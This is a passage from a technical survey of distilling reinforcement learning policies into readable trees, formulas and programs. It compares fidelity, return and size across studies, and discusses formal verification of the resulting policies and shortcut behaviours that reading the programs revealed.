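The same experiments make the 2018 results on unfamiliar tracks look less impressive. Verma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of a training track and a different test track. PROPEL's programs completed a lap in at least half the runs for 10 combinations and usually crashed on the other 10. The networks completed a lap that often for 2 combinations, and in both they were faster than the programs, with one lap taking 91 seconds compared with the program's 201.

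### INTERPRETER: trees printed as Python

Kohler and colleagues built INTERPRETER for their 2024 experiments on Atari and crop management. Its programs consist only of nested if-else statements, so it can use CART instead of searching through different program structures. CART selects the tests in those statements to reproduce the network's actions.

INTERPRETER collects states with DAgger or Q-DAgger and fits oblique trees with simple difference tests. It regularises the trees by limiting the number of leaves, which keeps them short. It then prints the best tree as Python code and merges redundant branches. The process takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor, mostly for running the task itself.

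INTERPRETER's programs could outperform their experts with only 16 nodes on classic control tasks and on the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. On simulated robots, they matched the experts for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but couldn't control Walker2d or Hopper. They also fell short on Atari Tennis, even with 64 nodes.

The HalfCheetah result is surprising because Ringer and Tokic's much larger ordinary trees lost nearly half of their expert's return on that task. INTERPRETER's difference tests may have helped, but the two studies used different experts, so the comparison is rough.

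A programmer can edit the Python version like any other code. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate INTERPRETER's Pong program against other kinds of policy. The program received the highest ratings, but ratings don't measure whether the practitioners could predict its actions.

### Formulas and rules for a mobile network

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data, choosing the operations as well as the numbers. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to distil two policies for a 5G mobile network and tested them on a live system with 14 smartphones. One divides radio capacity between three types of traffic, and the other determines when a phone switches from one cell to another.

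Each phone reports a dozen or more technical measurements. Small neural networks first combine these into a few "concepts" that experts have named, such as channel quality. For the capacity task, another neural network then proposes formulas over the concepts, and the search keeps those whose outputs are closest to the expert's. The formula for traffic that can't tolerate delay is:

score = 1.74 × stress + 1.26 × stress² + 0.62 × stress × load − 0.74 × channel quality

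If load is 0.5 and channel quality is 0.4, raising stress from 0.4 to 0.8 roughly triples the score, from 0.73 to 2.15. For the switching task, the method learns weights for possible if-then rules and keeps the strongest ones:

```
if new_signal − current_signal > 0.12 and new_load < 0.47: switch
else if current_signal < 0.32 and new_signal > 0.58: switch
else if service_problems > 0.50 and new_signal > 0.63
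        and new_load < 0.42: switch
else: stay
```

The distilled system kept 78 percent of the expert's reward on the capacity task and 87 percent on the switching task. The capacity result depends partly on two safeguards that supplement the formulas. The system corrects actions that break fixed limits, and it replaces an action with one that worked in a similar situation when a small neural network predicts a risk. Without these safeguards, the system kept only 62 percent of the reward on the capacity task.

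A network engineer can read exactly what the formula does, but can't see how the neural networks calculated "stress" or tell from the formula when a safeguard will override it. Lu and colleagues measured readability by counting symbols. Their capacity formulas had 56, compared with 532 for a decision tree on the raw measurements. They didn't test whether network operators could use the formulas or the tree.

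The concepts also made the search easier. Without them, the system kept only 58 percent of the reward on the capacity task. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, similarly found that symbolic forms scale poorly to algorithms with many inputs or with memory. They were distilling the algorithms that train agents rather than the agents' policies, but the number of possible formulas to search grows in the same way.

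### Searching without an expert

*Scheduling That Speaks* searches for programs without a neural network to copy, so its method isn't distillation. The programs schedule jobs on factory machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Each program chooses among five rules that factories already use, such as "shortest processing time first". One program tests two weighted sums of five features, including the share of machines available, to pick one of three rules.

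The search changes part of the current program at random, tunes the numbers in each new version with Bayesian optimisation, and keeps the version with the shortest schedule. This table shows how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones:

| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Best single factory rule | 17.7% | 7.7% |
| Neural network choosing between the rules | 17.0% | 7.1% |
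| Program after 100 trial schedules | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| Program after 10,000 trial schedules | 9.1% | 1.0% |

The search without a network failed on Aalborg but worked here, probably because the language is small and its commands are already sensible scheduling rules. The reward also arrives only when a schedule is complete, which makes it hard for a network to learn which choices helped. But the method trained on each scheduling problem separately, so the results don't show that one program would work well on new problems.

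The paper describes its programs as understandable to people. Its evidence for this is a language model's explanation of one program, not a test with factory operators.

### Transformers that write formulas

A search starts from scratch for every new network. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) instead trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to write the formula directly. Their agents live on a grid, eat grass and reproduce. Each has a small network with 300 weights, produced by simulated evolution rather than reinforcement learning.

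The training data consists of 450,100 randomly generated formulas, each paired with random inputs and the actions it outputs for them. From these inputs and actions, the transformer learned to predict the formula. Given 64 input-action pairs from an agent's network, it can write a formula that imitates that network. Training is the slow part, taking more than a day, but it happens only once.

The transformer took 0.63 seconds per agent in its fastest setting. On average, its formulas agreed with the networks more often than those from a genetic algorithm (a search that combines and mutates the best candidates) that ran for 45 minutes. One formula matched its network on 509 of 512 test inputs:

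action = whichever is largest of (grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age)

The agent moves in whichever of those three directions has the most grass, or moves down if its age is the largest of the four numbers. A reader can easily work out the action, but it is harder to say why an agent should compare its age with an amount of grass. INTERPRETER's crop program, which subtracted days from nitrogen, had the same problem.

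Wang and colleagues tested fidelity on random inputs rather than on situations the agents met, and didn't measure how long an agent would survive if the formula replaced its network. They also kept only 243 agents, all of which usually made the choice that gained the most energy. Such agents may be unusually easy to describe with a short formula. Wang and colleagues argue from the example above that formulas are easier to read than trees, but they didn't have readers compare the two.

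### Language models that write programs

In *Program Distillation*, a language model writes the policy as code, runs it and revises it based on the results. Zheng, Ren and He (2026) call the language model the "teacher", but it doesn't supply actions for the program to copy, and the method uses no trained reinforcement learning network. The model supplies general knowledge about the task and ideas for the code, while trial runs determine which versions to keep. The finished program runs without the language model.

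They tested ten language models on 27 Gymnasium-style tasks, including cart-pole, Pong and simulated robots, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. The starting programs averaged 0.204. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best final programs, which averaged 0.728, compared with 0.656 for neural networks trained with PPO. Five of the ten models beat PPO. Claude Opus 5's advantage over PPO was larger on tasks with a few discrete actions (0.864 versus 0.733) than on those with continuous actions (0.633 versus 0.603).

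The PPO networks had only one training run each, with at most a million steps per task, so longer training might narrow the gap. The tasks are also very well known, and the language models had probably seen solutions to many of them. The results may not carry over to a task that nobody has written about.

A search over programs can progress unevenly. In the recorded revisions, the first successful revision produced, on average, 69 percent of a run's total improvement. Changes to the program's structure succeeded about as often as changes to its numbers alone, but the typical successful structural change produced about six times as much improvement.

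Zheng and colleagues call the programs' logic interpretable, but they measured scores and running times, not whether people could follow the code. A language model can easily write a long program with many special cases, so a high score is weak evidence that a program is readable.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a method in which language models write the weights of a small neural network directly from a task description, instead of writing readable code. In all 18 runs, across three tasks, the resulting network had the highest possible probability of meeting its requirement. Verification software calculated that probability from a model of the task, so nobody had to read the weights.

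## Checking what the program lost: fidelity, return and size

A finished program may choose different actions from the expert network it was distilled from, earn a different return and be far shorter. If the program replaces the network, the different actions matter only when they change the return, but if it is used to explain a network that stays in control, each different action is an error.

### A tree that outperforms its expert

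On the power grid task, Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled a PPO network into the tree with 100 leaves and also into a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 much larger trees. The policies switch connections in a simulated grid to keep its lines from overloading. Each policy ran on 100 new episodes lasting up to three weeks of simulated time:

| Policy | Agreement with the network | Average reward | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
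|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

When the tree replaces the network, it performs 23 percent better. The forest does equally well, although it agrees with the network less often. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network hadn't finished learning and that it sometimes picks a poor action because it chooses partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Having the network always take its most likely action would show how much of the gain comes from removing that randomness.

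The same tree explains the network poorly. It gives the wrong action in more than a fifth of the test states, and even where the action is right, it can mislead an operator about which measurements the network's choice depended on. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input to see which ones the policies depended on. The network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree mainly on which busbar each element was connected to.

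A high return can also hide dangerous moments. In one episode that the tree survived, it briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so this hardly affects the total return. A developer replacing a neural network should therefore compare the worst moments of both policies as well as their averages.

### Equal fidelity, opposite results

In an appendix to their 2026 paper on learning trees from reward, Kohler and colleagues describe a task small enough to check by hand. An agent moves around a four-cell grid. It earns a reward only in the goal cell, at the lower right, and stays there once it arrives. The feature x is at most 1 in the two left cells, and y is at most 1 in the two lower cells.

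Every action is optimal in the goal, so an optimal expert can do anything there. Suppose it goes left. This table compares it with three trees that have one test each:

| Cell | Expert | Tree A: right if x ≤ 1, else down | Tree B: right if x ≤ 1, else left | Tree C: right if y ≤ 1, else down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | right | right | right | down |
| Lower left | right | right | right | right |
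| Upper right | down | down | left | down |
| Goal | left | down | left | right |

Trees A and B each match the expert in three of the four cells. Tree A is optimal, but an agent that follows tree B from the upper left cell walks back and forth along the top row forever. Tree C is also optimal, though it matches the expert in only two cells.

A tree with one test can't copy this expert exactly, because the tree has two leaves and the expert uses three actions. Whether the fitted tree is good can depend on how the software that trained the expert breaks ties between actions. Kohler and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates Q(s,a) for every state and action and then takes the action with the highest value. When several actions tie, as they do in the goal, a common convention is to take the first one in the list. In this task, that convention most often produced the expert that goes left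 in the goal.

Kohler and colleagues compared this convention with breaking ties at random, over 100 runs. Q-learning consistently found an optimal expert either way, but DAgger and VIPER produced the optimal tree more often when the expert broke ties at random. VIPER found it almost every time in that case. A developer could not have detected this difference from the experts' returns.

### How the choice of states changes fidelity

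The comparison above counts each cell once. Suppose instead that a developer records ten-step episodes starting in the upper left cell. The expert reaches the goal in two steps and spends the other eight there.

| Tree | Fidelity, each cell counted once | Fidelity on states the expert reaches | Fidelity on states the tree reaches | Steps spent in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 20% | 8 |
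| B | 75% | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 10% | 10% | 8 |

Tree B has by far the highest fidelity on the expert's own states, yet it never earns a reward. The two optimal trees have low fidelity because most of the records come from the goal, where disagreeing with the expert doesn't reduce the return. Tree B is still the most accurate of the three for someone who wants to know what the expert does in these episodes.

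When the program is meant to replace the neural policy, a better measure is the return lost through each disagreement, V(s) − Q(s,a), which comes from the analysis of DAgger. This loss is zero in the goal. In the upper right cell, going left loses two steps in the goal, because the agent has to walk back. An agent following tree B makes that mistake at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, and again at step 10, when it's too late to affect the return. It loses eight steps in total, which is the gap between its return and the expert's. But this calculation needs accurate values, and a developer with a simulator can usually run the student instead.

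Researchers often measure fidelity on records held out from the training data, to check whether the tree has memorised chance patterns. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* used 20,000 such records. But if the held-out records also come from the network's episodes, they leave out states that only the student would reach.

Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit, so their power grid figure of 78.3 percent doesn't describe quiet periods. The network used two of its 219 actions far more than the rest, so a policy that always took the most common one would agree with it fairly often. Reporting that policy's score alongside the tree's would make 78.3 percent easier to judge.

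### What extra size buys

A larger tree can usually copy its expert more closely, but it takes longer to read. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) distilled networks into trees with a maximum depth of 5 or 8. The deeper trees averaged 292 nodes and the shallower ones 60. The extra nodes raised the return from 446 to 476 on cart-pole and from −1,251 to −854 on Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pole upright. They made no real difference on a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, where the smaller trees scored 97 and the larger ones 96.

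Larger programs don't always have higher fidelity, either. The power grid tree has 199 nodes, yet it agrees with the network more often than the forest, which has 190,628. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the training data explain this. They recorded three randomly drawn actions for each state, so the same state could appear with conflicting actions. The tree seems to have learned the most common action, while the forest blurred the conflicting ones together.

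Some developers give up fidelity on purpose. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) distils game strategies that choose their actions at random with certain probabilities. Checking whether two such policies take the same action isn't very informative, so it compares the probabilities:

distance = sum over all actions of |expert's probability − student's probability|

If the expert chooses between two actions with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent and the student uses 70 and 30, the distance between them is 0.2. A second measure is the expected value that the student loses. Each test in the final tree uses only five of the 156 inputs, and the tree copies the expert's strategy less closely than one that uses all of them at each test. In exchange, readers see exactly the inputs that each test uses. A tree with 156 weights per test would either be unreadable or need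 a simplified display that left out some of the inputs it uses.

### Shrinking a tree within a guaranteed loss

With ordinary pruning, a developer estimates the loss by running the smaller tree and can be unlucky with the episodes. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl2+ε*, present a tool that calculates the loss instead. The user sets a limit ε, and the tool looks for a small tree that satisfies:

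|V(tree) − V(best policy)| ≤ ε

Both values are for the starting state. If the task is to reach a goal, V is the probability of reaching it, so ε = 0.01 means the tree's probability of success is at most one percentage point below that of the best possible policy.

The tool doesn't copy a neural network. It needs a complete model of the task, with every state, every action and the probability of every outcome, and works as follows:

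1. A model checker, which is software that calculates such probabilities from a model, finds the best possible value and a policy that achieves it.
2. The tool lists acceptable actions for each state and discards the states in which the choice doesn't matter.
3. It fits a tree to the remaining states, stopping early where one action is dominant enough.
4. The model checker calculates the tree's value. If the loss is above ε, the tool stops less early and tries again.
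5. The tool replaces tests with leaves for as long as the loss stays within ε.

In step 2, one way to find unimportant states is to compare the best and worst an agent could do from each. If the best policy reaches the goal from some state with probability 0.950 and the worst with 0.945, a user who allows a loss of 0.01 can let the tree choose any action there. Kinská and colleagues prove that these losses don't add up across states.

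Listing the acceptable actions takes more care. Imagine two rooms, each with a door to the goal and a door to the other room. With no time limit, walking into the other room is an optimal action, because the agent can still reach the goal from there. But a tree that takes this action in both rooms never gets to the goal, even though every single action it takes is optimal. The tool therefore accepts an optimal action only if it has some chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal. (It can also choose at random where all actions are equally good, since that gets the agent there eventually.)

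Kinská and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Each move has a 10 percent chance of sending it south instead. An earlier version of the tool wrote out the optimal policy as a tree with 33 nodes. Removing states the robot never reaches and making similar simplifications reduced the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. Allowing a loss of 0.001 reduced it to five. With the five-node tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, across to the right edge, and then down. This route is slightly worse than the best one because the robot may slide into an obstacle on the way up.

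They then tested the tool on 38 benchmark models, most of them with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. This table counts the trees with at most 15 nodes, the size that Kinská and colleagues call explainable:

| Allowed loss ε | Trees with at most 15 nodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 38 |
| 0.000001 | 28 of 38 |
| 0.01 | 30 of 38 |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing a loss of one in a million, far too small to notice in practice. (Numerical problems also kept the tool from handling some of the models at ε = 0.)

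A perfect copy of a policy can explain very little. In one benchmark, several processes pass tokens around at random until only one token is left, and the policy decides which process moves next. The earlier tool produced an exact tree with 1,317 nodes. The new one found that a single token is left in the end whatever the policy does, so the choices recorded in those nodes were arbitrary and there was nothing to put in the tree.

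The guarantee holds only for the model and its starting state. If someone put the hillside robot in a cell that the tool had ignored as unreachable, the tree would still give an action, but nobody would have checked whether it was sensible. The method also can't handle most robots and video games, because they have too many states or no exact model. Nobody has tested whether 15 nodes is a good limit for human readers.

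### Training a soft tree and hardening it

A developer could also avoid copying altogether by training the readable policy on the reward. Gradient descent can't adjust an ordinary tree, but it can adjust a soft one. Silva and colleagues replaced each yes-or-no test with a probability of answering yes:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w₁s₁ + … + wₚsₚ − b)))

Gradient descent can gradually change the weights w, the threshold b and the steepness α. A state goes down every branch at once, and the tree averages the action probabilities in its leaves, weighted by each leaf's probability.

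That makes a soft tree hard to read, so Silva and colleagues hardened it after training. They kept only the highest-weighted feature in each test, replaced the probability with a yes or a no, and kept only the most likely action in each leaf. These changes can reverse a decision. For example, suppose a test has weights of 2 and 1, a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 1. For a state with features 0 and 3, the sum inside the brackets is 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 − 1 = 2, so the probability of yes is about 0.88. The hardened test drops the second feature, so the sum becomes 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 and the answer is no.

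The effect on the reward varied greatly between tasks:

| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| The same, hardened | 499.5 | −88.0 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| The same, hardened | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Tree fitted to recorded actions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

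Hardening the tree cost it almost none of its score on cart-pole, but on Lunar Lander its score fell from positive to clearly negative. The hardened rule list lost nearly all of its score in the StarCraft battle, where the soft version had been the best policy. Both hardened policies still did better on all four tasks than a tree fitted to recorded actions. That tree is a weak baseline, though, because Silva and colleagues fitted it to a fixed set of records rather than collecting new ones with DAgger.

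The small loss on cart-pole isn't reliable either. When Marton and colleagues repeated the procedure with their own settings, hardening the tree reduced the return there from 500 to 128. The soft tree's return is therefore a poor predictor of the return of the hardened tree that people will read.

### Keeping the tree hard during training

Two later methods avoid the conversion by using a hard tree from the start. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains interpretable continuous control trees, or ICCTs. Whenever the agent acts, each test in the tree uses one feature and gives a definite yes or no. The algorithm treats the tests as soft only when it updates the weights, because it needs a gradient. This straight-through trick gives only an approximate gradient, but the rewards always come from the hard tree that a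 person will later read.

ICCTs produce continuous actions, such as a steering angle. Each leaf can hold a fixed number or a linear formula. One ICCT for Lunar Lander includes this path, in which angles and speeds are measured from the lander's own sensors:

```
if left leg is off the ground
   and horizontal velocity > −0.07
   and angular velocity > 0:
       main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2
       side engine = 9.8 × angle − 0.5
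```

Paleja and colleagues compared ICCTs with hardened soft trees, DAgger trees and networks. These are average rewards for four of their six tasks:

| Policy | Inverted pendulum | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping | Figure-8 traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 1,000 | 299 | 478 | 1,104 |
| Soft tree | 1,000 | 226 | 465 | 1,033 |
| The same, hardened | 5 | −452 | −43,526 | 323 |
| ICCT with a number in each leaf | 984 | 192 | 374 | 1,004 |
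| DAgger tree | 777 | 185 | 395 | 1,114 |
| ICCT with a full formula in each leaf | 1,000 | 301 | 477 | 994 |

Hardening after training worked very badly on these tasks, and hardening during training largely solved the problem. But the table doesn't show that training on reward is better than imitation. The DAgger trees should be compared with the simpler ICCTs, which also have a fixed number in each leaf. The ICCTs did clearly better on the pendulum and the DAgger trees did better on figure-8 traffic. On the other two tasks, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

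The formulas helped more, but they made the leaves longer. On Lunar Lander, ICCTs with eight leaves scored 190 with one feature per formula, 258 with two and 276 with three. With all eight features they scored 301, slightly above the large network. Paleja and colleagues treat formulas with fewer features as more readable, and they ran a user study comparing ICCTs with networks.

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, applies the straight-through trick to ordinary decision trees and trains them with PPO. A change to a test near the top of a tree can send many states down a different path, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on. It also uses a neural network to estimate V(s) during training, but the finished policy doesn't need it.

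| Policy | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | −72 | 241 | −191 |
| SYMPOL tree | 500 | −80 | −57 | −323 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | −854 |
| Hardened soft tree | 128 | −205 | −221 | −1,343 |

The SYMPOL trees averaged about 50 nodes, roughly a sixth of the size of the distilled trees, and outperformed them on three of these four tasks. Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL has no "information loss", and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats this when describing the method. The phrase means that the tree people read is the same one the algorithm trained. That tree can still perform worse than a network, and on Lunar Lander it scored almost 300 points lower.

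SYMPOL also showed that a policy can earn a high return without learning to find the goal. Its tree consistently solved DistShift, a small grid with lava and a goal in a fixed place, but the tree's tests showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Networks that solved the original task failed in the same way, but they had no readable tests that could have revealed the problem beforehand.

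### Why learning the tests one at a time is hard

ICCTs and SYMPOL fix the largest possible shape of the tree in advance and learn what goes in it. In 2021, Topin and colleagues proposed iterative bounding Markov decision processes, which allow the shape to be learned too. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, and their version makes building the tree part of the task. At each step, the agent can either act or test whether one feature is below some value.

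The agent sees only the limits it has worked out from the answers, not the state itself. In the four-cell grid, it starts knowing only that x and y are between 0 and 2. If it asks whether x ≤ 1 and the answer is yes, it knows that x is between 0 and 1, and it can go right. After each move, it forgets the answers and starts again. A policy that depends only on these limits is a decision tree, in which the questions are the tests and the moves are the leaves. The designer also sets a reward for asking, which affects how many tests the best tree has.

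Kohler and colleagues tested this approach on the four-cell grid. They set the reward for asking so that the best policy was a tree with one test. Over many combinations of settings, Q-learning found that tree in only about 3 percent of runs. When the agent could see the state, the same algorithm found an optimal policy in about 50 percent of runs. The failed runs often ended with a tree that had no tests and always made the same move.

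The hidden state makes learning hard because the agent sees the same limits at the start of every decision, whichever cell it is in. In the upper right cell, it would do best to go down immediately, but it can't know it's there without using a step to ask a question. The value of going down before asking a question is therefore an average over all the cells where the agent might be. That average shifts during learning, because each new policy visits the cells in different proportions.

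Letting the algorithm use the hidden state only during training helped somewhat, but it still didn't reliably find the best tree. To check that the hidden state was the cause, Kohler and colleagues built a similar task in which the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, as in ordinary classification. In that task the average doesn't depend on the policy, and the same kinds of algorithm consistently found the best tree.

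Kohler and colleagues also repeated Topin and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, with trees of depth 2 or less. In the original study, learning from reward and imitating a network worked about equally well, but in the new runs imitation did better. They recommend that researchers concentrate on imitation or on trees with a fixed shape, such as SYMPOL's. For a developer who already has a good network, distilling it and then measuring the student's return is still the simpler place to start.

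## Verifying and correcting the program

Test runs can miss faults in states that they never reach. Formal verification can sometimes prove that a policy never takes a dangerous action, or find a state in which it does. If the policy is a short program, a person may then be able to find the faulty line and change it.

### Turning a question into constraints

In their 2025 evaluation, Kohler and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that has to land. Could the policy ever push the craft towards the ground when it is already close? Suppose the policy is this small tree, made up for illustration, in which "speed" means how fast the craft is falling:

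```
if height < 0.5:
    if speed > 0.3: push up
    else: do nothing
else:
    if speed < 0.1: push down
    else: do nothing
```

If "close" means a height below 0.6, a dangerous state has to meet all of these constraints:

- height < 0.6, because the craft is close to the ground
- height ≥ 0.5 and speed < 0.1, because only this path leads to "push down"

The developer gives the constraints to a solver, software that searches for values satisfying all of them. Here it would find some, such as a height of 0.55 and a speed of 0, so the query is satisfiable (SAT). If "close" means a height below 0.4, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), because no height is both below 0.4 and at least 0.5. This proves that the tree never pushes down at heights below 0.4.

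A SAT result doesn't mean the craft will crash, because it may never reach the state the solver found or may have time to recover. An UNSAT result rules out one action but not a crash, since the craft could still hit the ground too fast while doing nothing. To rule out a crash, the developer also has to write the craft's physics as constraints that link each state to the next.

A larger tree needs one set of constraints for each leaf with the dangerous action. A ReLU network is harder to check because its formula depends on which hidden units are on, and even 20 units allow more than a million combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but how long this takes is hard to predict.

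### What Bastani and colleagues proved

Bastani and colleagues checked four properties of trees that they had made with VIPER:

| Task | Property | Tree size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | The paddle never misses the ball | 31 nodes | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole | The pole stays up for ten steps | 3 nodes | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart-pole | The system settles with the pole upright | 3 nodes, with formulas in the leaves | 3.9 seconds |
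| Atari Pong | Small changes to the state don't change the action | 769 nodes | Under 3 seconds per state |

The proof for simplified Pong is the most impressive because it covers games of any length. A solver can't check an endless game step by step, so Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same holds after every return, and the ball never gets past the paddle. They wrote the movements of the ball and paddle as constraints and used the solver to search for a starting state from which the ball doesn't return within 40 steps.

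The solver found a case in which the tree could lose, although the tree had played perfectly in ordinary tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two fixes. One added a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in those states. The other lengthened the paddle from eight units to nine, which changes the game and not the policy. With either fix, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

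The original network didn't fail in this case, so distillation may have introduced the fault. But Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network failed in other cases. A proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network, so it protects people only if the tree is the policy actually used.

The cart-pole proofs are narrower. The first covers only ten steps, a fifth of a second at the usual 50 steps per second, and uses simplified physics. The second proof concerns stability, which means that the pole settles upright and is a stricter requirement than keeping it from falling. A neural network and the tree distilled from it both earned the full return without being stable, so Bastani and colleagues instead distilled a controller calculated from the equations of motion. They proved that the resulting tree is stable if all four state numbers start within 0.03 of zero, again using an approximation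 of the physics.

They had no exact model of Atari Pong, so they measured how far the state could change before the tree's action changed. In the spacecraft example, the tree pushes down at a height of 0.7 and a speed of 0. Raising the speed by 0.1 changes the action, but the height alone would have to fall by more than 0.2 to change it. The action is therefore robust to any change smaller than 0.1, though this doesn't show that it is a good action.

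The same check on a network took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four states, and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Kohler and colleagues object that such comparisons also reflect differences in software, because trees and networks need different verification tools. Verification time also depends on the size of the tree. A DAgger tree with 7,967 nodes took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

### Which questions are hard in theory

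Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer certain questions about different kinds of model, without relying on particular software. The models had yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. In this table, "easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no method can guarantee this for every model, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

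| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these input values settle the output, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Can k or fewer of the input values settle the output? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

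The first question is the closest to the spacecraft query, which checks whether "push down" is still possible when the height is within a given range. This question is easier to answer for decision trees than for networks. The third question is hard for both, although for networks it belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still. Between trees and linear models, neither is easier to analyze on every question. *Local vs. Global Interpretability (2024)* extends this approach to questions about a whole model instead of a single decision.

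These results describe the worst case as models grow, so they don't show that any particular small network is hard to verify. A network with four hidden units has at most 16 on-off combinations, and a computer can check each one. The worst case can also overstate how hard a tree is to verify. Over 40 steps, the simplified Pong tree could in principle follow 16⁴⁰ different sequences of its 16 leaves, yet the solver finished in seconds. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures how well people understand a model.

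### Tests on small networks

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents (2025)* proved that one small neural network keeps the pole balanced indefinitely if it starts upright with the cart in the centre. Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree keeps the pole balanced for only ten steps, but from a wider range of starting states.

Other networks can be only partly verified. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution (2022)* used the ten-step cart-pole set-up from Bastani and colleagues and divided the starting states into 160,000 small boxes. The provably safe portion was between 62 and 78 percent, depending on how the network was trained, although all 100 sampled runs were safe. The remainder may also be safe, because this kind of verification overestimates which states the system can reach.

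Kohler and colleagues measured how verification time changes with network size. Nobody knows how to write queries that cover every risk, so they generated 500 random queries for each task by choosing ranges of states and actions. They timed only the UNSAT queries, since those prove a policy safe. Verification time rose roughly exponentially with network size.

Kohler and colleagues tested only networks, so the experiment gives a reason to prefer smaller networks but doesn't show that trees are faster to verify. Random queries may also be easier or harder than the questions a safety engineer would ask. Kohler and colleagues present the result as agreeing with Barceló and colleagues. They attribute a claim of exponential growth to that work, but the theorems in the table don't give a rate of growth.

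### Short formulas that fail forever

A program that is easier to verify isn't necessarily safer. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) distilled networks into short formulas for two tasks, one of which was swinging up a pendulum and keeping it upright. They then adjusted the numbers in the formulas to raise the average return until it was comparable to the network's.

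Next, Cyranka and colleagues searched for starting states from which the policy did very badly for a long time. The formulas had many more of these states than the deep networks, and small distilled networks fell in between. In some cases the pendulum repeated the same cycle forever instead of settling upright. They confirmed each failure with a computer-assisted proof that tracked rounding errors, to show that those errors hadn't caused it.

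The study covered only two simple tasks, and formulas for other tasks may do better. But the result is a good reason to verify a distilled program before replacing a network with it, even if the two have the same average return.

### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

Reading the program can reveal a problem that a solver would miss because nobody thought to check for it. This happened with Atari Pong in Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a small network on named features, such as the distance between two objects, and used VIPER to distil it into a tree.

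The agent played well, but the tree based its decisions on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99 percent, so following the paddle works almost as well as following the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

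To test this explanation, the researchers hid the opponent but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary deep networks trained on the screen image, even though heat maps had suggested that those networks used the ball and both paddles. The researchers got the idea for the test from the tree, but they found the deep networks' failure by altering the game. Hiding a paddle also gives a network images unlike any it has trained on, so a low score doesn't prove that the network had been following that paddle.

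Delfosse and colleagues corrected their agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. The new agent could play both versions of the game. In the original game, agents trained with this kind of human guidance averaged 17.5 points and those trained without it averaged 17.2, so the problem would not have been visible from the return.

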